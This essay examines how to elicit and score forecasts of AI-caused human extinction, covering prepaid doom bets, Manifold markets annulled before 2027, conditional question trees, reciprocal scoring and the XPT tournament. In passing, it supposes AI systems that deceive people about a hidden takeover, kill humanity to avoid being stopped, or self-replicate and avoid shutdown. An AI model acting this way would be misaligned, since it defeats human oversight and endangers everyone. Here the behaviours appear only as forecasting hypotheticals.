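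Reputation gives forecasters some reason to be careful before a question resolves. According to Manifold's FAQ, its traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progression. A trader who spots a danger early can also buy YES at 5% and sell at 15% once others become worried. The trader makes this profit before any catastrophe, but it depends on the beliefs of other traders, who could all be wrong. Rewards paid before a catastrophe, or for agreement with other forecasters, build on these incentives.

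### Reasons to report too high

Reputation can also push forecasts up. Hoga and Lehmann suggest that experts overstate risks to avoid blame, because people punish a failure to predict a disaster more harshly than a false alarm. They also describe the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts get most of their attention after a disaster, so someone who always predicts disaster can look better than a skilled forecaster.

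Both effects depend on people surviving to give credit or blame. They could raise forecasts that an AI system will cause 1,000 deaths, because journalists would then look for people who had predicted it. Extinction would leave no one to do this, though an expert who warns of it might still be praised now for taking the danger seriously, or mocked for exaggerating.

Some forecasters may also want to change policy. Lehmann notes that advisers usually have political views of their own and may shade their answers to get the decision they prefer. Suppose a forecaster on an extinction question values a higher published probability because it might persuade governments to regulate AI. Let b be what it would be worth to the forecaster, in units of score, to raise their report from 0 to 100%. With w at 0, the forecaster maximizes

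(1 − p) · ln(1 − q) + bq

and the best report is 1 − (1 − p)/b, or 0 if that is negative. For someone who believes 10%, the best report is 0 if b is 0.9 or less, 10% if b is 1, and 40% if b is 1.5. The honest answer comes out only by coincidence. A forecaster who fears that regulation would delay useful medicines has a negative b, and reports 0 for two reasons.

Someone could easily try to push the price in a small Manifold market. Normally other traders would profit by moving it back. In a market on extinction, they gain nothing by buying YES when the price is too low. When it is too high, they gain by buying NO only if the YES price is above the ceiling, which is 18% for a trader who has to wait four years, could earn 5% a year elsewhere and gets no loans.

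## Bets and questions that settle before the catastrophe

People can bet on the risk of human extinction if the bets pay out before it would happen. An optimist can pay a pessimist in advance, traders can bet on how a price will move before the deadline, and forecasters can bet on nearer events that bear on the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Existential Risks* that betting on human extinction is foolish because the winner could never collect, but this is true only of bets that pay out afterwards.

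### Paying the pessimist first

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Apocalypse Bet*, considered a bet between a pessimist who expects the apocalypse in 2020 and an optimist who expects it in 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist X dollars a year until 2020. If the world still exists then, the pessimist pays the optimist 2X a year until 2030. If payments had begun in 2007, the optimist would have paid 13X by 2020 and, if the world survived, collected 20X by 2030. Ignoring interest, the pessimist would have expected to profit if they thought the apocalypse had more than a 35% chance of arriving by 2020 (1 − 13/20).

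Econlib (2012), an economics blog, described a simpler version with one payment each way. The person predicting disaster receives $1 today and keeps it if the disaster happens. If it doesn't, they repay the dollar twelve years later, plus a normal return and a little extra.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

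Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and they are good resolution criteria. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so Caplan wins even after an AI takeover that leaves people alive there. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world using an AI under their control. If everyone seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of any AGI, the world counts as not ended, even if an AI might be deceiving them. That clause lets Caplan and Yudkowsky settle the bet without ruling out a hidden takeover. If either dies, their heirs can settle it.

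The terms imply a break-even probability of doom. Let p be the chance that the world ends before the deadline, and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The pessimist receives 1 now and repays 2 after 13 years with probability 1 − p. In today's money, the two sides are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

A pessimist who puts the chance above this expects to gain, and an optimist who puts it below this expects to gain too.

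Caplan complained that nobody else wanted the same bet, but in 2026 Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, accepted. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Caplan stands to double his money in under four years, instead of 13 in the earlier bet, which greatly changes the break-even probability.

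| Real interest rate | Break-even over 13 years | Break-even over 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | the pessimist gains at any probability | 27% |

At a 5% rate, someone who thought doom only 10% likely would gain by taking Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet but lose badly by taking Colbourn's side of the 2026 bet. If Colbourn was trying to make money, his acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's.

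Yudkowsky was not. He said in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had kept winning his. He wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world from ending, and he emphasized that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

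The economist Scott Sumner commented on the announcement to ask how the bet differed from any other loan. Financially, there is hardly any difference. *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that $100 now against $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end. So two people who agree completely about AI could still make the bet. If Caplan could earn only 3% elsewhere and Yudkowsky would otherwise have had to borrow at 8%, both would gain even if they were certain the world would survive.

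The essay also points out that a borrower gains in the same way from a utopia in which money no longer matters. Under a bet like Caplan's, the pessimist would still have to pay in that case, but would no longer care about the money. Willingness to borrow therefore suggests that someone expects radical change, but not necessarily takeover.

### Whether the pessimist will pay

An optimist who pays up front has to trust the pessimist for years, and the pessimist has every reason to spend the money. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), published in June 2024, describes a larger bet. Vasco Grilo, who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or a charity he chooses.

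Grilo could have earned about 5% a year in shares, which would have turned each euro into 1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet. To match that, he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised money (1.20/2), and he expected 90%. Since he thought extinction almost impossible, nearly all of the 10% he didn't expect to receive was due to the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

An optimist has to consider the risk that the pessimist will default together with the risk of doom. Someone who trusted Colbourn completely should take Grilo's side if they think extinction is less than 40% likely. If they see a 20% chance of default, the limit drops to 25% (1 − 0.60/0.80), and at a 40% chance of default the bet isn't worth making even if extinction is impossible. When an optimist refuses, others can't tell whether they fear AI or doubt the pessimist's finances.

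The people keenest to bet are also more likely to default. A commenter on Caplan's first bet suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk depended on how devoted he was to his thesis. Someone sure they will die in 2029 has no reason to save for a payment in 2030, and someone who plans never to pay has an incentive to accept the bet whatever they believe about AI.

Making the pessimist set the money aside would protect the optimist, but as Yudkowsky argued in the discussion of Grilo's bet, it would also remove the benefit to the pessimist. A pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has €10,000 less to spend before the end of the world than if they had not bet. The scheme helps the pessimist only if the optimist accepts some risk of not getting paid.

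Colbourn looked for a way around this. He had received a lawyer's advice that a contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable. Holding the money with a trusted third party would tie it up, and automated contracts backed by cryptocurrency would tie up even more, in case the cryptocurrency fell in price. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the stakes. For nearly a year before Grilo's bet, he had offered to bet up to $250,000 on similar terms and had found one taker, for about $30.

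A gift with conditions may be easier to enforce than a wager. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) contains such an agreement. In it, bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. Unlike Caplan's terms, this condition releases the pessimist if a catastrophe leaves only hundreds of millions of survivors, some of whom might otherwise try to collect.

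Paying in instalments limits the loss from a default, but it makes the break-even probability depend on when the catastrophe would happen. Ignoring interest, Colbourn needed to think the chance of catastrophe was above 33% if all the risk came before July 2026, and above 57% if it all came between the two payments.

People who take AI doom seriously can still have good reasons not to borrow massively. Caplan writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be doing so to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But Colbourn told commenters that he was "maybe 60%" sure of doom. At those odds, someone who borrowed all they could would have a 40% chance of living on with ruinous debts. Banks would also refuse most of the loans. They had already turned Colbourn down because he had no stable income, despite his property and investments.

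Readers also can't work out Colbourn's beliefs from the terms he accepted. He put the chance of not having to repay Grilo at about 50%, which means he would exactly break even on average, with no discounting. One commenter estimated that he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid only about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and that he thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same amount later. Another commenter objected that people who make losing bets for publicity make bets weaker evidence of what anyone believes.

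Prepaid bets solve the problem of rewarding someone who bets on a catastrophe, because the pessimist gets the money before it happens. But the sums are small, and each bet depends on the finances and motives of two particular people, so nobody can average a handful of them into a forecast.

### A market annulled three years early

Yudkowsky tried to get a price from many traders with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. If people are still alive at the start of 2027, the market resolves N/A and everyone gets their mana back. Until then, any profit or loss counts towards a trader's current wealth, so traders are betting on how the price will move.

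In early 2025 this market stood at 13%. An ordinary market on almost the same question, created by Martin Randall and open until 2030, stood at 5%.

The ordinary market's reward for betting on no may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. By the last section's arithmetic, a trader who had no loans and could earn 5% a year elsewhere should bet no on a market with five years to run only if yes is trading above about 22%. Both 13% and 5% were too low to attract that trader.

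But the ceiling falls as the deadline approaches, to under 5% with one year left. Anyone who bought yes at 13% in Randall's market to resell would have to sell before traders collecting safe profits on no pushed the price down. In Yudkowsky's market nobody ever collects on a no share, so nothing forces the price down, and a buyer can expect to resell at 13% if opinions don't change. The early annulment could therefore raise the price without changing anyone's beliefs about AI.

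The other main explanation is that the two markets attract different people. Readers who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market. They may know more about the subject than Randall's traders, or they may just be more pessimistic.

Other market prices give mixed evidence on whether Yudkowsky's 13% or Randall's 5% was more accurate. Ordinary Manifold markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12–13% at the time. If 13% was right for 2030, these prices leave almost no risk for the following 120 years, which is hard to believe, so they fit better with Randall's 5%. But another market due to resolve early put the chance of extinction at 32% if superintelligence arrived by 2030. If AI needs superintelligence to wipe out humanity, Yudkowsky's price implies a 41% chance of superintelligence by then (13/32), and Randall's only 16%. Forecasters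 at the time put the chance of AGI before 2030 at about 50% or more, so 41% seems closer to what people believed. However, the 32% market has the same design as Yudkowsky's and may have some of the same traders.

Normally, someone could profit from the gap by buying a yes share at 0.05 in one market and a no share at 0.87 in the other. The pair would cost 0.92 and return 1 if both markets paid out. But here the no share only returns its price. To find out which explanation is right, a market creator could open two markets with identical wording, annul one early, and recruit the same people to trade in both.

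### What holds the price in place

In a market on an election, traders care about each other's opinions only in the short run, because on election night a share becomes worth 1 or 0. Shares in Yudkowsky's market never settle this way, so a trader buys at 13% because they expect someone to pay more later, and that person buys for the same reason. If everyone expects the price to stay at 13%, nobody gains by moving it, whether the true risk is 1% or 60%.

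The price has some connection to the world as long as some people bet their honest beliefs without caring about profit. Traders who want a profit then have to predict how those people will react to news. This makes the market a running poll in which people can earn mana by anticipating the next result. It rewards traders who notice a danger before others do, but not those who are right about a danger that others never notice. If AI systems took over suddenly in 2026, the price would not rise beforehand, and a trader who had foreseen the takeover would have made no profit.

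Traders also have reasons to hide what they know. In May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before it was published, people who knew about it bought yes shares in a Manifold market on whether such a statement would appear by the end of the month. Several of them agreed not to buy above 55%, to keep the shares cheap. That market soon resolved on a public fact, which ended the arrangement. In Yudkowsky's market, such traders could keep the price away from their real opinion for as long as that was profitable.

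The profits are also smaller than they look. Annulment takes back even profits that traders have already cashed out, which "invariably surprises people", as the Manifold user dreev writes in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* A trader who buys yes shares for 50 mana and sells them for 150 has the extra 100 mana only until the start of 2027, when Manifold takes it back. The trader keeps only what the 100 mana earned in the meantime. At 20% a year, that is 44 mana if they sold two years before the annulment, but only 1.5 mana if they sold a month before. Losses shrink in the same way, because Manifold refunds them. Traders therefore have less and less incentive to trade carefully as the date approaches, and by December 2026 Yudkowsky's market was almost purely a poll.

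dreev mostly opposes annulment, but makes an exception when the creator announced it in advance. An annulment is unfair, or distorts the price, when it is likelier under one answer than the other. A market that resolves N/A only if everyone dies has this fault. Yudkowsky's annulment has much less of it, because it happens in every future in which people reach 2027, including those in which AI kills them in 2029.

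Manifold made this kind of market harder to run in 2024, when it announced that creators could no longer annul markets in typical cases. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reports that the company was planning at about that time to add a sweepstakes format that could pay real money. Manifold wanted to stop traders from selling at a profit and withdrawing the cash before an annulment, which would leave the company to recover it.

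Manifold has since gone back to using only play money, but moderators still control annulment, so Yudkowsky needs their cooperation. Even a small doubt that they will cooperate brings back some of the old distortion. If a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that the market will run until 2030 after all, a no share bought at 0.87 has an expected profit of 0.2 × 0.13, or 0.026, in futures where the trader survives, while a yes share held to the end has none.

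A creator could avoid clawbacks by resolving the market to its own price on a fixed date instead of annulling it. Traders would keep their profits, but they could also profit by manipulating the price. dreev considers a similar rule for markets on personal decisions and notes that anyone with enough mana to hold the price at 1% is guaranteed a profit. A market on price movements therefore needs to be resolved by something outside the market.

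### Near-term questions that bear on the risk

Several of Kendiukhov's doom markets settle on public statements. Two are about whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% or more than 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. Traders would still be alive to collect when he made the claim. But they are forecasting his stated confidence, and he might be wrong or have no time to speak before the catastrophe.

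Forecasters can instead bet on events that ought to change anyone's estimate of the risk. If C is the catastrophe and Q is a question that settles by 2030, then

P(C) = P(Q) · P(C | Q) + P(not Q) · P(C | not Q)

Suppose a forecaster gives Q a 20% chance of resolving yes, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall risk of catastrophe is then 0.06 + 0.04, or 10%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Learning the answer to Q would lower the expected score to 0.08, and knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would lower it to 0. Q is therefore about 11% as informative as that certainty, since it lowers the score by 0.01 out of a possible 0.09.

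McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees, which supplied the questions on power-seeking and administrative disempowerment, are one way to find questions like Q. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for conditional probabilities and built a tree of questions meant to be as informative as possible about AI risk. It also posted some of the conditional questions on Metaculus, where few people had answered them by early 2025.

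Such a tree makes only part of the forecast testable. In 2030 a resolver can settle Q, and Metaculus can reward those who predicted it. But the claim that the risk is 30% if Q happens is as hard to settle as the original question, and forecasters have the same weak incentive to report their true estimate.

The institute also looked for informative questions in a 2023 study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, argued and proposed "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

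The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their views. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

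One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, one from each group, resolving a top question was expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

The number should be small for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned forecaster and a sceptic both give METR's finding a 40% chance. The concerned forecaster, now at 20%, would go to 35% after a yes and 10% after a no, while the sceptic would stay near zero. The gap between them would become about 35 points or about 10, and the average weighted by those chances is still 20. The answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two disagree about how likely the finding is. If the sceptic gave it a 10% chance and was right, the concerned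 forecaster would end up at 12.5% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues found that expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little of the groups' disagreement, so no question about those years could do much to resolve it.

Most of the disagreement was about later decades. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a broad set of severe outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 40% and 30%.

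The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not strong cruxes for either group. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so some participants evidently trusted their colleagues' future judgement more than any single event.

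The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't rule out the existence of better questions. Its results still suggest that a platform full of near-term questions could show who is best at forecasting events up to 2030 without showing who is right about 2100.

### Betting on protective laws

A pessimist who can't profit from doom can profit from its prevention. Suppose a forecaster gives a moratorium on new data centres a 10% chance, and gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving with one and 40% without. If money is worthless after extinction, a yes share is worth

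(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

to the forecaster, who would happily buy it at 0.15 from someone who also thinks the moratorium is only 10% likely. The bet settles on a public law while both are alive.

But if many pessimists did this, the market would overstate the chance of a moratorium, and readers couldn't recover either probability from the price. Pessimists who want money for safety work might prefer to bet on no, because extra money could matter most if the law narrowly failed and hardly at all if it solved the problem. A bet on yes also gives whoever bets on no a reason to oppose the law.

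### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

A market on a disaster that leaves most people alive can pay whichever side wins. Scrooge McDuck tries to use this in a set of markets on AI disasters, some with a 2029 deadline and others with a 2040 one. Traders forecast disasters of increasing size, and readers can see how the forecasts change as the disasters approach the size at which traders could no longer collect.

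In or before March 2025, the markets with the 2040 deadline gave 60% for a thousand deaths, 25% for a million and 7% for a billion. The probability for a million deaths was about 0.42 times the probability for a thousand. If that ratio held for each further thousandfold increase, the probability would be 10% for a billion deaths, higher than the market's 7%, and about 8% for all eight billion people. Extending the steeper drop from a million to a billion gives about 5% for everyone.

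Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is a reasonable way to forecast accidents, whose sizes often follow a power law. It works less well if small and large disasters have different causes. A fleet of badly programmed vehicles might kill a thousand people by mistake. An AI system that kills everyone would probably do so on purpose, to prevent people from stopping it, and would have no reason to stop at a billion. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold that an AI disaster that killed half a billion people would usually kill everyone. This implies that the probability curve flattens out at the largest death tolls, which prices for small disasters can't test.

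A sudden takeover is a problem for every near-term question because it might give no warning. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. The first expects a smaller disaster to come before any catastrophe and thinks that, if a catastrophe is coming, there is an 80% chance the smaller disaster happens by 2032. The second thinks this is true of half the risk and that the other half would come without warning. If no smaller disaster has happened by then, the first should lower their estimate to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, but the second only to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. Someone who expected no warning at all should stay at 50%.

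Sceptics can fairly object that if a theory predicts nothing unusual before the catastrophe, no earlier evidence can support it, and that people could defend almost any fear this way. But many pessimists hold a less extreme view. The concerned group in the institute's study would have become less worried if METR found no dangerous capabilities by 2030, so they expected some signs in advance.

If an AI system killed a million people in 2028, governments might restrict AI so severely that a takeover became less likely than before the disaster. Forecasters who expect that reaction should lower their estimate of takeover risk, while those who see the disaster mainly as evidence that AI is hard to control should raise theirs.

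## Scoring forecasters against each other instead of the outcome

An organizer can score a forecast about 2100 by comparing it with other people's forecasts, and pay the forecaster within days. Forecasters will still be alive to collect the money, so they have no reason to ignore futures that end in catastrophe. But their rewards depend on other people's forecasts, which may be wrong.

### How reciprocal scoring works

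Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organizer recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. If the other team's median for extinction is 2%, someone who answered 10% is eight points off and loses 64 times as much as someone who answered 3%.

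Forecasters who are scored against each other have a reason to seek the truth if they know that someone in the group always does. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. Each would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the modelling, they have to do it too to match that person's answer, so only agreement on 500 million is stable.

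The argument assumes that people who work through a question carefully expect others who do the same to reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI takeover, because the two sides in the 2023 study of why people disagree about AI risk still disagreed widely after eight weeks of work.

Karger and colleagues also give a model in which a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the other forecasters, with weight π. The best answer is

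(α · own estimate + π · expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who thinks the others are unbiased expects their average forecast to equal the forecaster's own estimate, and so reports that estimate honestly. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize for matching them as about the truth. That forecaster does best by answering 1.9%.

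Karger and colleagues reply that nobody will expect such a bias if the organizer chooses forecasters known to be well calibrated. But those forecasters mostly earned their reputations on questions that resolved within two years.

Private information causes a similar problem, since a forecaster gains nothing by using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which everyone on the other team would probably miss.

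### Two studies of the method

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. They recruited 1,479 people online, excluded 195 for reasons such as rushing or failing attention checks, and asked the remaining 1,284 people ten questions about 30 June. Subjects included oil prices, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India.

The researchers assigned people at random to three groups. In one, 423 people competed for five $100 prizes for the best Brier scores. Another 428 could win the same prizes by coming closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. The 433 people in the control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy didn't affect their chances of winning.

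On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored on the outcome, −0.52 for people scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people scored on the outcome did slightly better than people scored against the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51, p = 0.03).

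This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match experts as to match reality. It is weaker evidence about questions that nobody will ever settle, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for the best Brier scores, so the reciprocal group was predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to predict the outcome. The reciprocal group's forecasts also did not match the panel's on some questions. Its median for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 of the group scored on the outcome, while the panel's was about 75,000. People in the reciprocal group may have given their own best guesses instead of predicting the panel's.

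In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams predict only each other's forecasts. The 22 forecasters in the final sample estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 hypothetical policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a bundle of mask measures and a three-week stay-at-home order to save over 40,000 lives, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest.

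Some of that agreement follows from logic, since a ban on gatherings of more than ten people also bans gatherings of more than fifty, and the bundles contained other policies on the list. Still, most participants seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average.

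Agreement and honesty didn't make the forecasts accurate. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September. These errors could be found by comparing the forecasts with the death counts. A similar error in the policy estimates could go unnoticed, because nobody can count the lives that an unused policy would have saved.

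### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It used the method for long-run questions, including those about extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. It could score short-run questions against their actual outcomes.

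Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted other participants' forecasts, a pairing that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended. This removes the conflict in the earlier example, because someone who believes 10% and expects others to say 1% can enter both numbers. But the reciprocal score then rewards only the prediction of other people. It improves the participant's own probability only if predicting careful forecasters' answers also improves the participant's own view of the risk.

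The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The 3% shouldn't be read as the view of the whole AI field. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters.

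According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%. Predicting others' views well doesn't necessarily make these people better at forecasting extinction, or their number a better estimate.

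But the same pattern would appear if the low figure were badly wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 participants believe the risk is 0.3% and the other 30 believe it is 10%. The median is 0.3%. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, the 70 will predict the median more accurately than the 30, whether the true risk is 0.01% or 50%. There is some evidence that this happened. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That doesn't tell us whether they misjudged the risk itself.

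A defender could answer that people who predict others well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, so the skill involves more than holding popular opinions. The tournament's short-range questions could be used to check whether more accurate forecasters give lower estimates of risk.

### What the resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

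| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated green technology, and the experts made larger errors. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

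The Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-run risks. This undercuts the defence of the 0.088% figure, because even if people who predict others well are also more accurate in general, more accurate forecasters in the tournament did not tend to give lower or higher estimates of risk.

The AI results are a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38%, but perhaps not by much. When the tournament asked superforecasters to assume AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median for AI extinction rose from 0.225% (their answer in that survey) to 1%. Someone who accepts their other views but is now sure AGI will come by then should move to about 1%, still well below the experts' 3%.

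Results in 2030 may not settle the disagreement either, because experts and superforecasters often gave similar forecasts for that year (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). One exception is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Reciprocal scoring didn't cause the misses on AI progress, because those questions had outcomes to score against, but it would have made the misses harder to correct. A participant who gave the Olympiad gold a 60% chance eventually deserved an excellent score. Under reciprocal scoring, if that participant had also expected the other team to say 60%, they would have received a terrible score in 2022, and the result in 2025 would not have changed it.

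Published estimates can make a shared error more likely. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. A forecaster guessing what strangers would say could start from 5% without thinking about AI. Karger and colleagues would discourage this by requiring visible contributions to team discussions and rewarding good written arguments. The tournament did pay for persuasive arguments, but one participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

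### A market that settles itself

A prediction market could also do without the outcome, most simply by paying traders according to the closing price. Lehmann calls such a market a bubble because, as in Yudkowsky's market, nothing ties the price to the outcome. One group of researchers had to pay traders this way when the scientific replications they were betting on took too long. The prices turned out to have predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but Lehmann points out that this doesn't support the design, because participants had thought they were trading in an ordinary market.

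Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose something more careful. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever they know privately, and reports a probability once. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. The market pays everyone else for improving on the forecast just before theirs, using the last forecast in place of the outcome. If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the last one is r, the payment is

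r · ln(q/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the gain in logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability r.

Suppose the current forecast of a catastrophe is 10%, and a new forecaster, Dana, has evidence that makes her believe the probability is 20%. She thinks later evidence will probably be reassuring, with a one in four chance that the last forecast will be 50% and a three in four chance that it will be 10%, for an average of 20%.

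| Dana's report | Payment if the last forecast is 50% | Payment if it is 10% | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.51 | −0.37 | −0.15 |

Dana gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, because she expects the last forecast to equal that belief on average. This holds for anyone who expects later forecasters to know everything they know and more. If Dana expected better-informed people to give higher forecasts on average, she should already have raised her own estimate.

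The random closing time keeps forecasters from knowing that they are last. The last forecaster gets a flat fee whatever they report, so if they knew they were last, they would have no reason to think hard, and their forecast would be a poor standard for scoring everyone else.

Dana might still gain by exaggerating. The formula gives a larger reward when two confident forecasts agree than when two unsure ones do, so she could report a more extreme number in the hope of making later forecasters more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having enough people with enough independent evidence forecast after her and before the last forecaster. The number needed depends on how good their evidence is. If each person has a private clue that is right 90% of the time, the researchers' formula shows that 11 later forecasters keep the average effect of a false report below one percentage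 point. The number rises to 45 if the clues are right 70% of the time, and to 461 if they are right 55% of the time.

Evidence about AI takeover is probably closer to the 55% end, and much of it is public, so hundreds of forecasters who have read the same papers don't supply hundreds of independent clues.

The proof also assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational and risk-neutral, and would agree if they had the same information. Such forecasters should converge once they know each other's views. But few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds over months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others, so real forecasters of AI risk don't seem to fit these assumptions.

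Without it, forecasters may no longer earn the most by reporting what they believe. If half of the later forecasters will say 1% and half will say 20%, regardless of what they hear, the last forecast will be 10.5% on average. A forecaster who wants the largest payment should then report 10.5%, even though nobody believes that number.

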